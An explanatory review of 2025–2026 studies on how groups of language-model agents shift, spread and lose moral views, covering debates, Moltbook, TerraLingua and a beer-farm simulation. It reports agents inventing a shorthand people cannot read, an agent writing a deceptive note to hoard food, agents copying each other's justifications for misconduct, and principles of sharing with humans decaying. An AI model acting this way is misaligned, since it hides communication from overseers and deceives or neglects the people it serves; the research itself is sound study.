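In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave moral dilemmas to six models: GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, QwQ, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Working alone, each model first rated how acceptable it would be to break a moral rule for a better overall result, on a scale from 1 to 7. Two or three copies of the model then discussed the dilemma for six rounds, with instructions to work towards a shared judgement.

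Groups of models were more willing than single models to accept direct harm, such as pushing one person to their death to save five. A group's odds of giving a higher acceptability rating were about 1.8 times a single model's, which would raise a 40% chance of calling the act acceptable to about 55%. All six models shifted this way, although GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. Discussion made no clear difference when the harm was less direct, such as flipping a switch that kills one person and saves several.

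Human groups shift in the same direction, and one study traced this to people becoming more sensitive to consequences. The pooled results for all six AI models resembled this, but the individual models differed. GPT-4.1 became more willing to break a rule when breaking it did the most good. Groups of Llama 3.3 also became more favourable to some choices with the worst overall outcomes, a shift that concern for consequences can't explain. The paper reports that groups became more impartial between strangers and people close to them, but its figures for individual models show no clear increase in impartiality in any model and a clear decrease in three.

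It is unclear whether the copies persuaded each other. Conformity alone would not obviously produce this shift. If each copy approves of an act 40% of the time, a majority of three approves only 35% of the time, so following the majority would make groups less willing to accept harm wherever single models mostly reject it. But the single models had no chance to reconsider their ratings, which could explain some of the shift. Keshmirian and colleagues also looked for features of argument that make people more utilitarian, such as less emotional language, but these didn't explain the change.

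### Who speaks first

In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate who was to blame in 1,000 everyday disputes, for up to four rounds. They took the disputes from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was at fault, and chose the posts on which commenters disagreed most.

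When Claude and GPT-4.1 gave their first verdicts at the same time, they agreed on 66% of the disputes. When Claude went first and GPT-4.1 could read its verdict and explanation, they agreed immediately on nearly 90%, compared with only 40% when GPT-4.1 went first.

In the simultaneous debates, GPT-4.1 read Claude's explanations only after giving its own verdict. It then changed that verdict in 3% of all disputes, or about 9% of those on which the two had disagreed. Hearing Claude first removed roughly 70% of their disagreements, assuming the two would otherwise have disagreed as often as they did when answering simultaneously.

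Whether a listener has already answered doesn't change how sound an argument is. An agent that has worked out its own case has more to weigh against a new argument, though, so some effect of order could be reasonable. But Claude showed nearly the opposite pattern. It changed its verdict in 28% of disputes when the two models answered simultaneously, and showed almost no tendency to follow a model that had spoken before it in the same round. The verdict therefore depended heavily on how the researchers arranged the debate and which model they put in each position.

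There are also some signs of persuasion. An AI labeller listed the values that each explanation appealed to. In simultaneous debates that began with disagreement and ended in agreement, the overlap between the values the two agents appealed to grew by 30% to 60%, compared with 6% to 17% when they never agreed. Claude and Gemini often took up GPT-4.1's appeals to personal autonomy after changing their verdicts. These appeals may have persuaded them, or they may have switched for some other reason and then used the appeals to justify the change.

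*Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study, found that speaking order had no significant effect. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B debated 131 disputes about relationships on which human raters were evenly split. The two studies don't really conflict, because Liu's team tested whether order affected the agents' confidence and how often they agreed, rather than which verdict won. Their agents had also formed an opinion before the debate started, as GPT-4.1 had in the simultaneous debates.

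Each agent in this study played a character with a given age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. Ideology and personality affected the verdicts most, and libertarian characters reached agreement more often than authoritarian ones. These differences might still reflect reasons, because a character can give an agent different moral premises even though it adds no facts about a dispute.

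Another of the team's tests is harder to explain that way. GPT-4o rated blame on a scale from 1 (the author is at fault) to 5 (the other person is at fault), and its ratings averaged 2.7 when it judged as an outsider. The average rose to 3.3 when the researchers told it to imagine being the author, and fell to 1.8 when it imagined being the other person. Given the same facts, GPT-4o shifted blame toward whichever side it wasn't playing. Liu and colleagues also found that agents became more confident during a debate whether or not they changed their rating, so an agent's confidence afterwards is weak evidence about the arguments it heard.

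These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be steadier.

### Chains of copies

A moral view could pass through thousands of agents, well beyond a debate that lasts a few rounds. The closest experiment here concerns language rather than morality. In *GLOSSOGEN*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) had two agents treat a fictional alien. One could see the symptoms and the other had the treatment instructions. Because every character they sent used up time, agents running on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 invented a shorthand that people could not read, but only when they could also discuss their conventions between rounds.

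The researchers then replaced one of the agents with a newcomer that could see the agents' earlier messages and actions, but not the discussions in which they had agreed on the shorthand. Newcomers learned it anyway, including weaker models that had failed to invent one themselves. So agents can pick up a convention from seeing it used, without hearing the reasons for it. A moral rule might spread in the same way, although a bad one may do less visible harm than a bad shorthand, which kills the alien.

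Copies of one model might also share attractors. Under the theorem of Griffiths and Kalish, a chain of learners who all have the same prior drifts towards it. Copies of a model come much closer to sharing a prior than people in a town do, because they have the same training and differ only in their instructions and what they have read. If they also learn roughly as the theorem assumes, a thousand separate chains could start from different arguments about flogging and mostly end up at the same view. An observer might mistake this agreement for a thousand independent discoveries, though it would come from the prior the copies share.

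The formula for how many independent voters three agents are worth extends to *n* agents:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

A group of *n* agents is equivalent to fewer than 1/ρ independent voters, however large *n* is, where ρ is the correlation between the agents' judgements. If ρ is 0.6, a million copies of a model are equivalent to fewer than two independent voters, and the millionth copy adds almost no information to the first few. The copies' shared leaning could still be a good one, since a model learns from a great deal of human moral argument.

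None of these studies measured whether copies of a model share moral attractors. To test this, researchers could start some chains with an argument for a view and others with an argument against it, then repeat the experiment with a different model. If each model's chains ended with the same view whatever the opening argument, but that view differed between models, the models' leanings would explain the result better than the arguments would.

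### A social network for agents

Moltbook is a discussion site, similar to Reddit, where only AI agents are supposed to post. It opened in late January 2026 and looked like a chance to watch these processes on a large scale. More than two million agents registered within weeks. They discussed whether they were conscious, and some announced a religion based on crustaceans.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether the agents influenced each other. They compared an agent's posts before and after it commented on another agent's post. The agent's posts moved no closer to that post than to a random post from the same day. Votes made no measurable difference either, as an agent's next ten posts were no more like its popular posts than like its unpopular ones. The most influential accounts changed from day to day.

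Li and colleagues call this "interaction without influence". Their method measures how similar texts are in meaning and wording, so it detects changes of subject well but changes of opinion poorly. An agent that went from defending flogging to opposing it might use mostly the same words. The result is therefore strong evidence against the agents absorbing each other's interests and style, but weaker evidence against moral persuasion.

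Other evidence suggests that the agents encountered little argument that could have persuaded them. For *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days. Their classifier found no argument in 65% of the links between a comment and its post, and disagreement in 0.01%. More than 91% of authors never returned to a discussion they had started. *Form Without Function* reports that the agents kept no memory between sessions, but Li's team lists memory among the platform's features. Without memory, an agent persuaded in one session could have no trace of it in the next.

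The platform's instructions did change the agents' behaviour. An agent typically downloaded a checklist from Moltbook every half hour and followed it. Advice to upvote good posts had little effect until the platform made it a step in the checklist, and then the agents complied. If someone added "say that flogging is wrong" to the checklist, opposition to flogging could appear across the site in an afternoon. Lewontin's conditions would not hold, because the agents would have learned the view from the checklist and not from each other, though an observer who counted opinions might see a moral movement.

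People may also have written or prompted many of the posts. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) reports that security researchers traced a claimed 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 human accounts, and that a flaw let people post as any agent. Li used the timing of posts to estimate how much people intervened, because an agent running on a schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person will prompt it at irregular times. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15% were regular enough to look autonomous, 55% looked human-influenced and 30% fell in between.

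None of the six most striking phenomena, which included the religion and the claims of consciousness, began with a clearly autonomous agent. But the timing of posts is an imperfect guide to autonomy. An agent that posts every four hours would look autonomous even if a person had written its opinions into its instructions, and an agent can post irregularly for technical reasons. The accounts' timing was also unrelated to signs of human involvement in their content or in their owners' profiles. The best support for judging autonomy by timing comes from a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand and the irregular accounts came back first.

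So Moltbook is only weak evidence for or against the idea that views spread among AI agents. A view that spread there might have spread among the agents' owners instead, and the agents might not have influenced each other because they remembered so little.

### Norms that outlive their authors

In *TerraLingua* (2026), twenty agents running on a version of DeepSeek-R1 started on a grid where they had to find food. They could share energy, steal it or use it to produce offspring, and none could live for more than 100 steps. They could also leave written notes for later agents to read, edit or destroy. The paper compares this setup to dual-inheritance theory, because offspring inherited a slightly altered version of their parent's personality and the notes passed on culture.

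Agents wrote notes that built on earlier ones. In one run, a record of first meetings led to proposals for cooperation, then to a formal system for sharing energy. In another, agents disputed a norm in writing across several lifetimes. One ordered everyone to report to a "command hub". Agents later wrote that they should pursue their own goals, and one threatened to destroy anyone who collaborated without permission.

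To test the effect of the notes, the researchers ran a version in which agents could write notes but not see any. These agents showed the least altruism and the most aggression, but their populations lasted 2,251 steps on average, compared with 1,671 in the main version. The notes therefore made agents kinder without making the population last longer. The researchers ran each version only five times, and used another AI system to label altruism and aggression.

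The notes could also mislead. One agent wrote that food was scarce in the south, and its private reasoning shows that it wanted the southern food for itself. A reader could have checked this claim by walking south, but exploring would not have settled whether everyone ought to obey the command hub. The researchers traced which notes descended from which, but did not test whether accurate or well-argued notes lasted longer.

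### Copying whoever does best

Users can also spread norms among AI assistants without making any moral argument. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users, who each chose one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and told it to act either selfishly or for the collective good. The models wrote strategies for games in which the group does best if everyone cooperates, but each player can gain by not cooperating.

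After playing, each user looked at one other user, chosen at random, and might copy that user's model and attitude. The further that user's winnings exceeded their own, the more likely they were to copy. In larger groups, this success bias led to populations that were mostly selfish and did badly overall.

One of the games shows why group size matters. Each player has one unit and can keep it or contribute it. The game doubles all contributions and divides them equally among the *n* players, so a contributor gives up 1 and gets back 2/*n*. The contributor's net loss is 0.5 in a group of four and about 0.97 in a group of 64. Everyone would have 2 units if all contributed and only 1 if nobody did, but a user who copies the neighbour who ended up with more will tend to copy someone who kept the unit. If the population abandons cooperation through this kind of copying, the case for cooperating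 is still as good as it was before.

### Principles that cost something to keep

*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) went further by letting agents rewrite their own principles. The simulation had 100 farms, half growing barley and half growing hops, each run by an agent using OpenAI's gpt-6-luna. Two farms had to trade to make beer. Each then decided how much of its beer to send to humans and how much to invest in expansion. Every round, 40 farms closed, and new ones replaced them. The more a farm had invested, the more likely it was to win a new farm, which inherited its written principles. At the end of each round, the agents revised their principles based on their results.

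Nobody in this economy argues that humans deserve less beer, but farms that share are at a disadvantage. Suppose 90 of the 100 farms send half their beer to humans, 10 send none, and all of them trade. A selfish farm invests twice as much as a sharing one. If *p* is the proportion of farms that share, and nobody revises anything, the next proportion is on average

*p′* = 0.6*p* + 0.4 × 0.5*p* / (0.5*p* + 1 − *p*)

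The sharing farms fall from 90 to about 87 after one round, 46 after eight and 4 after twenty.

Sharing farms can resist by refusing to trade with selfish ones. But if each kind trades only with itself, a farm's success depends on how common its kind is. Suppose a fraction *p* of farms share. A sharing farm invests half its beer and finds a partner with probability *p*, so its average investment is proportional to 0.5*p*. A selfish farm invests all its beer and finds a partner with probability 1 − *p*, so its average investment is proportional to 1 − *p*. Sharing farms therefore do better only while they make up more than two thirds of the population. Below that, refusing to trade hurts them more than it hurts the selfish farms.

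Chassang tested four sets of starting principles, with ten runs of 100 rounds for each.

| Starting principles | Share of beer sent to humans | Units of beer sent to humans | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send at least half to humans | 14% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Also refuse partners who don't commit to sharing | 22% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Also refuse partners who aren't selective about their own partners | 27% | 3,472 | 76% |
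| Share less and relax the refusals when others share less | 33% | 4,334 | 77% |

The flexible principles in the last row did best, perhaps because farms that held them could survive among selfish farms. But sharing declined over time under all four sets of principles. With the first three, it averaged only about 6% in the last 20 rounds.

Most of the principles faded gradually. An agent could keep only ten, and it might weaken its rule about humans, add conditions to it or replace it with a note about which seeds grew best. This is guided variation, and expansion then selected among the results. The decline shows that a moral principle can lose out without anyone hearing an argument against it. It doesn't show that concern for humans would always be a handicap, because Chassang built the conflict between sharing and growth into the game.

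Real AI agents may spread views more through text than by multiplying. In a mid-2026 incident, AI agents adopted one another's justifications for misconduct. Chassang compares this to the spread of memes.

### Would sound arguments last?

None of these studies measured whether sound moral arguments outlast arguments that are merely persuasive. The debates recorded verdicts, the Moltbook studies recorded topics and timing, and the farming game had no arguments to compare.

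Whether a sound moral argument spreads further than an unsound one could depend on how often agents drop each argument after being persuaded. Suppose every agent that holds an argument tells it to one new agent per round. A sound argument for fines persuades 50% of those who hear it, and an unsound one persuades 60%. If agents can check the court ledgers, 5% of those who hold the sound argument drop it each round, compared with 25% for the unsound one. The number of agents holding the sound argument then grows by a factor of 0.95 + 0.50 = 1.45 per round, and the number holding the unsound one by 0.75 + 0.60 = 1.35. If both start with the same number of holders, the sound argument is about twice as common after ten rounds, although it persuades fewer of those who hear it. If nobody can check the ledgers and both arguments lose 5% of their holders each round, the unsound argument grows by a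 factor of 1.55 and ends up almost twice as common as the sound one.

Researchers could measure these rates by pairing each sound argument with a version containing a planted flaw, as in the example of the judge's speech. They would do this for both sides of each moral question, to distinguish a model's preference for good arguments from a preference for one conclusion. A separate test on agents that had seen neither argument would show how persuasive each was on a first reading.

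The arguments would then enter populations whose agents can keep, rewrite, drop or pass them on, with newcomers replacing some of the agents in each round. The populations would differ in whether they had access to the ledgers and whether their agents were copies of one model or several different models. Agents in another group would reconsider the arguments alone and pass nothing on. After perhaps 50 rounds, people who didn't know where each argument had come from would check it for flaws. The Price equation would then separate the changes due to selection from those due to agents repairing or garbling the arguments.

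If sound arguments became more common than equally persuasive flawed ones, whichever side they supported, that would be good evidence that soundness helps an argument last. The researchers could also reverse the ledgers' figures halfway through and see which agents kept repeating the old argument for fines.

Planted flaws would cover false facts and bad inferences, but not moral premises. To test a moral premise, the researchers could ask agents to examine it and see whether they still accept it. Copies of one model might all keep the same bad premise, so people and other models would have to examine it too.
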